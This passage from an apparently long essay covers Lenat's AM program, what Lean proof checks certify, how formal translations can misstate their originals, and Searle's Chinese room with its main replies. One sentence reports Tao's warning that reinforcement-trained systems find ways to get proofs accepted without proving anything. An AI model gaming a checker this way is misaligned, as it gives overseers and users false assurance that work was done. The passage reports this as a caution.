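If we delete the line about first items, and change the name in the last line to match, the definition is true of any two lists of the same length. AM made this kind of generalisation. It then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length became equal, and found that replacing every item with the letter T did this. The lists (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers". Joining (T T) to (T T T) gives (T T T T T), just as rows of hyphens give 2 + 3 = 5 in the p-q system.

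The program AM reached primes by examining numbers and their factorisations. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the sums covered the even numbers, and generated the conjecture that every even number is a sum of primes. Christian Goldbach had made essentially the same conjecture in 1742.

Lenat next tried to make a program discover new rules of thumb in the same way, but the attempt failed. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that AM worked by making small changes to pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, which McCarthy had based on ideas from the foundations of mathematics. A small change to a mathematical definition in Lisp therefore often gave another sensible definition. Rules of thumb had no such relationship with Lisp, so the same kinds of changes almost always made them useless or worse. Lenat and his colleagues then designed a new language that divided each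 rule into dozens of parts, so that small changes would usually make sense.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, described this as a question of "where the meaning really resides". McCarthy deserves some of the credit for AM's discoveries because he had already put a good deal of mathematics into Lisp. Haase adds that AM produced only rows of Ts, and that Lenat connected the rows with numbers by naming them. He admits that someone could dismiss this as a philosophical complaint, since AM went on to do arithmetic with the rows whatever they were called. His more practical criticism is that the method that produced the rows could not work on its own results. AM used it only once, so it could not group numbers into new kinds of object as it had grouped lists.

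People depend on notation as well. Whitehead praised algebra for letting mathematicians take steps without thinking, and we don't give its inventors all the credit for later theorems. But mathematicians can invent a new notation when the old one stops helping, whereas Lenat had to invent one for his program when Lisp stopped helping.

### What a proof assistant certifies

Machines now do much of the translation too. In *autoformalisation*, a machine translates ordinary mathematical or technical text into the language of a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* describes a system called Gauss, from the start-up Math, Inc. Its developers gave it a paper on the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, and it produced about 120,000 lines of code that passed the checks of the proof assistant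 Lean. Such work had often taken people months or years.

To see what those checks guarantee, consider an example adapted from a talk by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. It begins with a definition and a theorem:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, m = 2 * j + 1
theorem odd_square (m : Nat) : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m)
```

The definition makes a natural number m odd if some natural number j satisfies m = 2j + 1, and the theorem states that the square of an odd number is odd. A person or an AI system then supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. If someone tries to prove that 3 is odd by offering j = 2, Lean rejects it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. These checks help even excellent mathematicians. De Moura recalls that Terence Tao found a mistake in one of his own papers when Lean rejected a step. The step needed n − 3 to be greater than zero, but Tao had assumed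 only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3.

Lean's kernel cannot check that the formal statement is the one its author meant. If the translator forgot the "+ 1" in the definition of `IsOdd`, the term would apply to even numbers instead. Lean would still accept a proof of `odd_square`, because the square of an even number is even. Trying to prove in Lean that 3 is odd would expose the mistake, but someone would have to think of running that test.

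Other mistakes are harder to notice. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a true statement into a false one, or the reverse. If a translator accidentally assumes that n is an even prime greater than 2, Lean will accept any conclusion about n, because no such number exists.

De Moura concludes that AI will write proofs and even draft statements, but a human must still check that the formal statement is the intended one. A person also has to judge whether the theorem was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

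### How often do translations match their originals?

Measuring whether a translation is faithful is difficult. Lean rejects a translation with faulty grammar, but it accepts the mistaken definition of "odd". Researchers can check whether a machine's statement and an expert's imply each other, but any two theorems do, since each can be proved without using the other. The check is useful only if researchers limit it to short, simple proofs, and then it may reject a good translation written in a different form. Otherwise, experts have to read every translation, which is slow.

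In 2025, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh examined miniF2F, a set of 488 school and olympiad problems that developers use to compare theorem provers. Each problem has an English version and a Lean version. In published results, the best systems scored 97% on translation and 69% on proof. If both figures held and errors were independent, a combined system should have solved about 67% of the problems. When the three researchers required a system to start from the English and counted only proofs that matched it, the best result was about 36%.

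Much of the shortfall arose because the English and Lean versions of more than half the problems did not match. Sometimes the Lean version was easier. After the researchers corrected both versions, the best combined result rose to 70%. The mismatches had remained for years in one of the field's standard tests, which shows how easily people overlook them when the proofs keep passing.

A formal statement can also be weaker than the intended one without containing any mistake. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes an email he received in May 2026. ChatGPT had found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, and a company called Logical Intelligence reported that its system had translated the whole paper into Lean. Buzzard and a colleague read the result and found that the system had proved only that the counterexample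 exists if a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove, and nobody had yet proved it in Lean.

The conditional statement was valuable, and it was a fair translation of a paper that relied on the theorem. But someone who heard only that Lean had verified the counterexample would have thought that the proof depended only on the axioms of mathematics. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided a newer model to a complete version that didn't assume the theorem. The model wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write.

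### How much mathematics Lean can express

A translator can use only concepts that Lean already has or that the translator defines. De Moura estimates that mathlib, which has more than 200,000 theorems, needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. sounds less optimistic in Scientific American, where he says many areas still lack the building blocks needed for formal proofs.

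These assessments are compatible. A single missing definition can block every theorem about the object it describes. Stating a theorem also requires much less than proving it, because a proof may depend on decades of earlier results. For example, in 2025 Buzzard thought formalising the number theory behind the Erdős counterexample was a fantasy, but a year later an AI system had formalised a large part of it. The range of mathematics that can be formalised is growing quickly, and machines can now write the missing definitions as well as the proofs.

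But every new definition may fail to match the concept it is meant to express. Buzzard describes checking a different counterexample, which concerned a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier. A colleague sent him a 1,076-line file written by an AI system. After making sure that the code would not damage his computer, Buzzard checked that the final statement used only concepts from mathlib, that it really claimed a counterexample, and that Lean accepted the proof. This took him less than five minutes. He did not have to follow the proof. Nor did he have to examine the definitions, because other mathematicians had been using them for years. If the system had written fifty definitions of its own, he would have had to read them all.

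### The same gap in software

Programmers use proof assistants to show that software works. In a March 2026 talk, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression library, in Lean. The system then proved the code correct "for every possible input", which testing could not have established.

A program is correct if it meets its *specification*, a formal statement of what it should do. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this, although it compresses nothing. Whoever writes the specification has to think of adding that the output should follow a standard format, or usually be smaller than the input.

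A proof about a program also relies on assumptions about everything around it. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three systems, each running across several computers, whose developers had proved central parts correct. They found 16 bugs, and some crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most lay where the proved code met unproved code, for example where the developers had made a wrong assumption about the network or the operating system. The proofs were still valuable because they ruled out the errors they covered, but users could easily have expected more from the word "verified".

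A proof is easier to use well when its conditions are explicit. Suppose a theorem shows that a program running one task at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. The theorem does not cover longer inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or wrong answers that cause no memory error.

### Has learned translation removed the boundary?

Learned translation removes some of the need for a person to put problems into symbols. A person has to extend HAGeo's language, but a system that can read a paper, choose a formal representation and write missing definitions requires much less human help.

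The remaining part resembles MYCIN's trouble with cholera. MYCIN gave the same advice for two patients if their doctors entered the same answers, and Lean's kernel gives the same verdict on two identical statements even if one author meant odd numbers and the other meant even ones. Adding a formula that describes the author's intention would not settle the matter, because someone would have to check that this formula matched the intention too. People can still make a mismatch much less likely by asking for proofs of simple cases, such as a proof that 3 is odd, or by having several translators work separately and comparing the results. It also helps if the system that writes the proof cannot alter the statement. De Moura quotes Tao's warning that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, are very good at finding ways to get a proof accepted without proving anything.

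On the ability account, success at translation would be much better evidence of understanding than success at derivation. The sentence "Every even number is the sum of two primes" is false as written, because 2 is even and the smallest sum of two primes is 4. A good translator adds the missing condition that the number is greater than 2. Making such choices correctly across many fields takes a broad range of abilities, and a resolution program's right answers show none of them.

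Faithful translation of mathematical papers into Lean would answer Chalmers and colleagues only in part. A mathematical paper already results from high-level perception, since its author has defined the objects and left out whatever does not matter. To test the step that Kepler took, researchers would have to give a system years of raw observations with many irrelevant quantities and no hint that a law connects two of them. Faithful translation also leaves open whether the system knows what its symbols are about, because it connects English words with Lean formulas, which are also symbols.

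The most telling cases may be those where the original text is wrong. Buzzard had language models write an account of a topic he needed for a proof. He read it, missed a false claim, and passed the text to Logos, a group developing a formalisation tool. Logos told him the claim was false and supplied a counterexample. A faithful translation of a false sentence is a false formula, so when the proof failed, someone or something had to work out whether the translation or the text was wrong.

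## Does the Chinese room show that running a program is not enough for understanding?

A system that translates English correctly into Lean may not know what any of its symbols are about. John Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself give a computer that knowledge, however well the computer performs. He first made the argument about a program that answered questions about restaurants.

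### Schank's story program

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives two examples. In one story a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other he is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip. Neither story mentions whether the man ate the hamburger, but any reader can tell that only the satisfied customer did. Schank's programs could also answer questions about details like this that a story left out.

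They relied on *scripts*, which are stored descriptions of what usually happens in familiar situations. A much simplified restaurant script might list five events: the customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If a story mentions only that a satisfied customer ordered and paid, a program can match those events to the list and infer that the customer ate. A customer who storms out departs from the script, so the program needs further information about what angry customers do. People wrote the scripts, as they had written MYCIN's rules.

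The program in Searle's example was SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Schank wrote in 1978 that SAM understood stories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he used "understood" in a technical sense. In that sense, SAM understood a story if it could build a chain of causes and effects that represented the events.

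Searle attacked a bolder claim, which he called *strong AI*. It holds that running the right program is enough to have a mind and understand, and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the view that computers are useful tools for testing theories about the mind. He acknowledged that Schank might not accept strong AI, but he thought Newell and Simon did, because they had written that computers could have exactly the same kind of cognition as people.

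### The man in the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell it from Japanese. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He recognises all the symbols by shape alone.

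The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and call the symbols Searle returns answers. Searle knows none of this. After a while the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, his English and Chinese answers look equally good. But he knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Since he does what Schank's computer does when he answers in Chinese, he concludes that "the computer has nothing more than I have" in the case where he understands nothing.

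In Searle's view, a computer's understanding "is zero". By comparison, he says that he understands English well, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all. His complaint differs from McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN, because adding facts about dehydration could have improved MYCIN. The man in Searle's room could receive any number of extra rules about restaurants and still not know that the symbols were about food.

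*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one of several recent works that retell the Chinese room story, calls the story's framing tendentious because it presents a language with more than a billion speakers as unintelligible. The argument does not need Chinese. When Searle (1990) retold the story for a general audience in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he began by asking readers to think of any language they did not understand.

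Other writers had imagined similar scenes. In the *Monadology*, Leibniz asked readers to picture walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill. They would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained perception. Turing's paper machine put a person in the place of a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich (pen name A. Dneprov), in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle's version has the advantage that one person does all the work, so we can ask him whether he understands.

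### A narrow argument and a wider one

The story supports an argument about one program and one language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

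This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a claim by drawing a false consequence from it. Whether it succeeds depends on what "anything that runs it" covers, since the man might be only part of what runs the program.

Searle later gave a more general argument, which does not mention Chinese:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
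3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are enough to produce them.

The room is there to support premise 3. Searle also supports it by supposing that the man gets bored and decides to read the Chinese symbols as chess moves. Someone looking through the window might read them as predictions about the stock market. The symbols fit all these readings, just as the theorems of the p-q system fit both addition and the multiplication of powers of two. (Some philosophers reply that a rich enough internal structure would rule out the unwanted readings.)

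### What Searle does not claim

Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded people as biological machines. He left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon or vacuum tubes. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he stressed that his result was that running a program does not by itself guarantee mental contents, not that "a computer can't be conscious".

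Searle set no limit on what programs can do. *AI prediction case study 3* points out that this makes the thought experiment useless for predicting how well AI systems will perform. For the same reason, performance cannot refute the argument. If a program proved theorems that no mathematician could, Searle could accept every proof and still deny that the program understood any of them.

Searle thinks people believe that running a program is enough for understanding because they confuse simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet, and he sees no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything. But some simulations do produce the real thing. If a computer simulates a clerk adding a column of figures, its total is as good as the clerk's. Searle would answer that the computer produces just a numeral, such as "4", which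 has meaning only for us. Neither comparison can settle the dispute, which is over whether understanding is more like getting wet or more like getting the right total.

### The systems reply

According to the *systems reply*, the most common response to the argument, the man understands no Chinese but the system as a whole does. On this view, he is like a computer's central processor, one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the paper on which he works.

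Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The man still does not know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Since the whole system is now part of him, Searle concludes that it cannot understand Chinese either.

The last step is doubtful because a part of a person can do something that the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball. Most people who can catch a ball don't know how to solve these equations. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore does not prove that nothing inside his head understands it.

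Searle also found it absurd that a person and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the person did not. His opponents had misquoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper", and when he complained in The New York Review of Books, they asked how the difference could matter so much. Both phrases make the system sound much simpler than it could be. Suppose that the rule book listed a reply to every possible 20-character message written with 3,000 common Chinese characters. It would need 3,000²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹. Even if only one in a billion billion of those messages made sense, the book would have more entries than the Earth has atoms. A usable rule book would instead need rules for analysing sentences, keeping a record of the conversation and drawing on a great deal of stored knowledge. This complexity makes it less absurd to suggest that the system understands, though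 it doesn't show that it does.

Searle also objected that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand, since we can describe a stomach as processing information. Defenders can reply that a stomach cannot answer questions. Searle anticipated this reply and said that the Chinese symbols contain no more information for the man than food does, because the information exists only for the people who interpret it.

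Searle later claimed that the moving molecules in a wall could count as running the word processor Wordstar, if someone matched them with the program's steps. David Chalmers and Ned Block answered that a computer runs a program only if its states match the program's steps and would also have matched them if the input had been different. Typing a different letter changes what a word processor does, and nothing comparable is true of the wall. This seems right, and it means that running a program is a fact about how a machine would behave, not just a label an observer gives it.

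Searle objected that defenders of the systems reply beg the question by insisting without argument that the system understands. The objection is fair against anyone who offers the reply as proof of strong AI. But Searle was trying to prove that strong AI is false, so he has to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, while a critic only has to show that he has not done so.

### The virtual mind reply

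Defenders of the *virtual mind reply* suggest that running the program could create a new mind, roughly as running a video game creates a character. The character might speak only Chinese and be afraid of heights, although neither is true of the console. Similarly, if anything in the room understands Chinese, it may be this new mind rather than the man or the man plus the paper.

David Cole developed this reply by asking what the conversation would be like. Schank's program answered questions about other people's meals, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would express memories, opinions and a personality that came from the program and were not Searle's. Cole adds that one program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with each speaker denying any knowledge of the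 other's language. One mind could not have such incompatible traits, so Cole concludes that neither speaker would be identical to the man or to the whole system.

A novelist can also create two characters with incompatible memories, and neither character understands anything. Cole's examples show that any understanding in the room would not be Searle's, but they do not show that the room contains any understanding.

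Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that Searle has not ruled out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or two minds that exist at once without sharing any experiences. Suppose someone claims that running a certain program always produces a toothache, and a man runs it by hand. Nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt. If the claim were true, the pain would belong to a separate mind that depended on his work with the symbols rather than on his brain activity, and he could sincerely report that he felt fine.

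John Haugeland objects that the memorised version has the same flaw, because it asks what it would be like for Searle to carry out another mind's operations, and his experience of doing so is irrelevant. The mathematician Roger Penrose considers a version in which the population of India does the processing. He thinks it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise without affecting the consciousness of anyone involved. Penrose is right that this would be strange, but he appeals to plausibility, whereas Searle had offered a refutation.

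### Simulating a brain

A critic might reply that the fault lies in Schank's kind of program rather than in programs generally. Suppose a program simulates the sequence of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the program does everything her neurons do, it seems arbitrary to say that she understands the story and the computer does not.

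Searle finds this an odd reply for a supporter of strong AI, since the attraction of strong AI was that nobody would need to know how the brain works. He then replaces the symbols with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves by following rules written in English, and each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The right Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

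The man matters much less in this version. He only turns taps, so we can't rely on his knowledge of his own mind as we could in the original story. We have to judge whether a huge network of pipes could understand, and nobody has any experience with that question. Churchland and Churchland (1990) observe in *Could a Machine Think?* that no single neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

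Searle offered another version of the Chinese room against neural networks, in which a gymnasium full of people who speak only English act as the parts of a network. Churchland and Churchland calculated that simulating a brain this way would take at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the combined populations of 10,000 Earths. They assumed one person for each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons and a child to run along each of the roughly 10³ connections per neuron. They thought that such a system probably would think if it faithfully copied a brain.

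Thought experiments about replacing neurons one at a time pose a stronger challenge to Searle. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells with chips that each send the same signals as the cell they replace. Your speech would not change, but Pylyshyn wrote that if Searle is right, at some point you would "stop meaning anything by it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a version in which Searle himself operates the artificial neurons by radio for a patient named Otto. As more neurons fail and Searle takes over their work, when would Otto notice a difference? If he did notice, he could not tell anyone, because his words would be the same as before.

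Gradual replacement can remove something important. A concert hall could replace the 80 members of an orchestra one at a time with perfect loudspeakers. The audience would hear the same music throughout, but by the end there would be no musicians. Anyone could discover this loss by counting the musicians on stage, whereas a defender of Searle has to say that Otto's understanding disappears without leaving any trace in what he does or reports.

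Searle can reply that what chips can do is a question for science. He claims only that an artificial brain would need causal powers equal to those of a real one, just as an electric engine needs enough power to move a car as fast as a petrol engine does. But he does not say which powers matter. Churchland and Churchland point out that the relevant powers presumably do not include the power to smell bad when rotting. They cite artificial retinas that the engineer Carver Mead and his colleagues built from electronic circuits. The output of these retinas closely resembled that of real ones, though they used none of the chemistry. If the relevant powers lie in how signals affect one another, a computer might have them too.

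### How do we know that other people understand?

We judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do. According to the *other minds reply*, we should judge a computer the same way and conclude that it understands Chinese if it passes the same tests.

Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they understand. We can have good evidence for something that isn't there, as when an actor cries convincingly. He granted that behaviour is evidence. If we met a robot that behaved just like a person and knew nothing else about it, he wrote, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had thoughts about the world. But he thought we would give up the idea once we learned that the robot was following a formal program. By contrast, we attribute beliefs and desires to a dog because its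 behaviour makes sense only if it has them, and because we can see that it has eyes, a nose and skin like ours.

This is a reasonable account of why we treat behaviour as better evidence of understanding in a dog than in a robot, but it relies on his wider argument. Learning that a robot runs a program gives us a reason to deny that it understands only if we already think running a program is not enough for understanding.

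Critics add that Searle's kind of understanding might make no difference to anything. They appeal to *zombies*, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no conscious experience. If understanding requires consciousness, zombies understand nothing, though nobody could tell them apart from people who do. Nor could natural selection have favoured people over zombies, since predators and mates would have treated both alike. This last point is weaker than it looks, because evolution might have produced useful behaviour through conscious understanding simply because brains could do it that way, even if another mechanism would have worked as well.

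### Should we trust the intuition?

Block wrote in his 1980 commentary that Searle's argument depends on intuitions that certain things do not think, and that science might give us good reason to overrule those intuitions. Steven Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens cannot believe that humans think once they discover that our heads are full of meat. The aliens are wrong, even though their intuition is as firm as Searle's.

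Larry Hauser questioned even the man's judgement about himself. The man's impression that he understands nothing does not strictly imply that he understands nothing. People usually know whether they understand a language, but perhaps the man understands Chinese unconsciously. This is hard to believe, since he could not use a single Chinese sentence to order lunch or to warn a friend about a fire. The systems and virtual mind replies are better because they can be correct even if the man is right that he doesn't understand Chinese.

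Daniel Dennett thought the story misleads us about speed. He argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly to escape danger is not intelligent in any practical sense. A modern language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, all of them in use, needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A person doing one of these every second, without sleeping, would take more than 6,000 years.

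His point is a good one about intelligence but less convincing about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times as fast as we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin likewise sees no rational objection to a conscious computer that takes one step every thousand years, though he admits the idea is exceedingly odd. The room's slowness therefore gives us more reason to distrust our reaction to it than to deny that it understands.

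Churchland and Churchland made that case with a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are enough to produce it.

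Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that his room does not understand Chinese, but objected that he was not entitled to assume that syntax could never be enough for semantics, since strong AI's hypothesis was that it could. They compared him to a critic of Maxwell who argues that electromagnetic forces alone are not enough for light, because waving a magnet in a dark room leaves the room dark. Maxwell's theory is still correct, because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵ for anyone to see them. Only further research could have shown that the critic's premise was false.

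Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and symbols do not. A symbol's only power is to bring about the next step of a program when a machine runs it. Further research cannot reveal hidden powers in zeros and ones, because people defined them without any. Searle also argued that anyone who credits the machine's hardware with the necessary powers abandons strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

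Many critics think Searle's wider argument goes wrong by treating a running program as purely formal. A program printed on paper is purely formal and does nothing, but a running computer is a physical system whose states cause one another. Chalmers illustrated the point with a parody which argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake. That argument fails because following a recipe involves more than the words on the page.

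The parody also helps Searle. A cook who follows every step of a cake recipe but uses cement instead of flour does not get a cake. Recipes need the right ingredients, but strong AI claims that the right program produces understanding whatever it runs on. Defenders of strong AI such as Chalmers have to argue that understanding depends on the pattern of causes that a program sets up, and that this pattern is the same in silicon, neurons or water pipes. This may be true, but the parody does not support it.

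### Simon and Eisenstadt's empirical version

Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt tried to turn the dispute into one that evidence could settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their 2002 paper "A Chinese Room that Understands" accepted that Searle had refuted *logical strong AI*, the claim that any program that passes Turing's test must understand. But they defended *empirical strong AI*, the claim that it is possible to write a program that convincingly meets the ordinary criteria for understanding.

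Simon and Eisenstadt compared Searle's room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unconscious cues from his trainer. Close observation exposed Hans, and they thought it would expose the man in the room too. On their account, understanding a word means using an *intension*, a way of picking out the things the word applies to. They argued that three existing programs used intensions, which the programs learned by associating words with things they detected through sensors. They thought it was easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because people can inspect a program in detail.

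With their approach, researchers can check whether a program that calls something a cup does so by a method that would also pick out other cups. But Searle could accept all their findings and still deny that having an intension in this sense amounts to knowing what a word means. Their programs also learned from sensors, so any understanding they had might not come from running the right program.

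### Fluent language models

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room because he considered a program that could converse like a native speaker to be science fiction. Language models now converse fluently about almost anything, so that objection no longer holds. It is less clear whether they affect the argument in any other way. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes researchers as "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write.

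Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review evidence that these models can solve tasks that people once thought required humanlike cognition, together with failures that show how differently they work from people. Both the successes and the failures matter a great deal on the ability account. But fluency alone cannot refute Searle's argument, and mistakes cannot support it, because he assumed from the start that the man in the room answers fluently and without error.

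Churchland and Churchland argued that neural networks escape Searle's argument because they do not work by applying rules to symbols. A language model is a neural network, but it runs on digital computers, which carry out each step as arithmetic. A person with enough paper and time could do the same arithmetic. Searle made this point about the networks of 1990, and it applies equally well to current ones, so if his original argument works, it also works against language models.

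Language models weaken one of Searle's supporting claims. Searle wrote that any meaning in a computer exists "solely in the minds of those who program them" and those who use them. This described Schank's program well, because someone at Yale had written the restaurant script and knew that it was about restaurants. Nobody wrote a restaurant script for a language model. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted text well, and its developers do not know what most of those numbers contribute. Researchers now study these models by recording which parts become active and tracing how one affects another. If some part of a model turns out to stand for restaurants, its developers did not assign it that meaning. A defender of Searle can still say that the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text and those who read the answers.

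A model's statements about whether it understands are not good evidence, because developers can train it to claim or deny understanding. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questioned ChatGPT in 2024, ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words, but later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning.

*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) warns that people may project understanding onto a machine that has none, but may also dismiss real understanding, if it ever arose, as a good imitation. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that nobody can say what these models understand without first defining understanding, so it asks instead how the models represent the meanings of words and sentences. Researchers can make progress on that question, but an answer would not settle whether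 representing a meaning in this way is the same as knowing it.

### Understanding and consciousness

To refute strong AI, Searle's supporters must defend the step from "the man does not understand Chinese" to "nothing in the room understands Chinese". They have not done so, because the memorised rule book does not rule out a second mind. For the wider argument, they must defend a form of premise 3 that applies to running machines as well as to symbols on paper. Supporters of strong AI must defend the claim that the right pattern of causes is enough for understanding in any material. Objections to the Chinese room do not establish this claim, and few critics offer direct evidence for it.

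The answer also depends heavily on whether understanding has to be conscious. Searle tied the two closely together in his later writings. In 1980 he had already distinguished a mind's own intentionality, or aboutness, from *derived intentionality*, which a sign has only because someone interprets it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he identified the mind's own intentionality with conscious intentionality, and that in 1992 he described the mind as consisting of subjective experiences "right down to the ground". Dennett accused him of confusing meaning with the consciousness of meaning. Searle also disagreed with Chalmers over whether words such as "pain" and "belief" have one meaning for what a state does and another for how it feels.

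The link between understanding and consciousness matters because the man's evidence is his report that he has no conscious grasp of the Chinese symbols. If understanding must be conscious, his report shows that he does not understand them, though there could still be another conscious mind that does. If understanding can be unconscious, his report shows much less. A system might use Chinese words to keep track of hamburgers, debts and promises without any experience of doing so, and on the ability account it would understand those words at least in part.

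There is also an argument against computational theories of consciousness that does not rely on the Chinese room. Maudlin, who rejected Searle's reasoning, gave it in the same paper. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain input produces a toothache. A machine called Klara runs it, using a row of water troughs as its memory, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin then describes a simpler machine, Olympia:

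1. Someone records which troughs Klara uses during the run and puts them in a line in that order.
2. A mechanical arm moves along the line and fills or empties each trough exactly as Klara did. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it is not running the program.
3. Someone connects a jammed copy of Klara to each trough. If the water level ever differs from the recorded one, that copy starts up and takes over.

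With the copies connected, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so it counts as running the program. But on the recorded input, the levels always match, so the copies never move. Only the arm does anything, and it does the same thing with or without the copies. If consciousness at a given moment depends only on what is physically happening at that moment, adding copies that do nothing cannot produce a toothache. In that case, running the program is not enough for consciousness.

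A defender of computational theories can reject that condition and hold that consciousness also depends on what a system would have done with a different input. Critics of Searle had used the same idea to explain why a wall is not a word processor. The idea is harder to accept for consciousness, because it implies that disconnecting a motionless machine could stop a pain. Even if Maudlin is right, his argument concerns only conscious states, so it would count against a program's understanding of Chinese only if understanding has to be conscious.

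## Do axioms and rules fix what their symbols mean?

Searle's wider argument depends on the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, and his critics objected that he had assumed it. Logicians can examine this premise without the Chinese room thought experiment, by working out which interpretations a set of axioms allows. Their results mostly favour Searle, but they raise the same difficulty for people as for programs.

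### Taking care of the syntax

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, put the optimistic view in a motto: if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself". The motto is correct if the system's axioms are true under some interpretation and its rules are sound, because everything the machine derives is then true under that interpretation. But it does not explain where the interpretation comes from. Logicians specify the symbols and rules first and supply a semantics separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

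Haugeland also argued that the choice of interpretation is far from arbitrary. Imagine finding a machine that prints rows of digits and arithmetical signs that make no sense as they stand. Perhaps they are in code, with "1" meaning "equals", for example. Here are three of its outputs under two possible codes:

| Printed | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| `= 5 = 1 ÷` | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
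| `7 1 ÷ 9 2 ×` | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| `= ÷ 3 − 1 − 8` | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |

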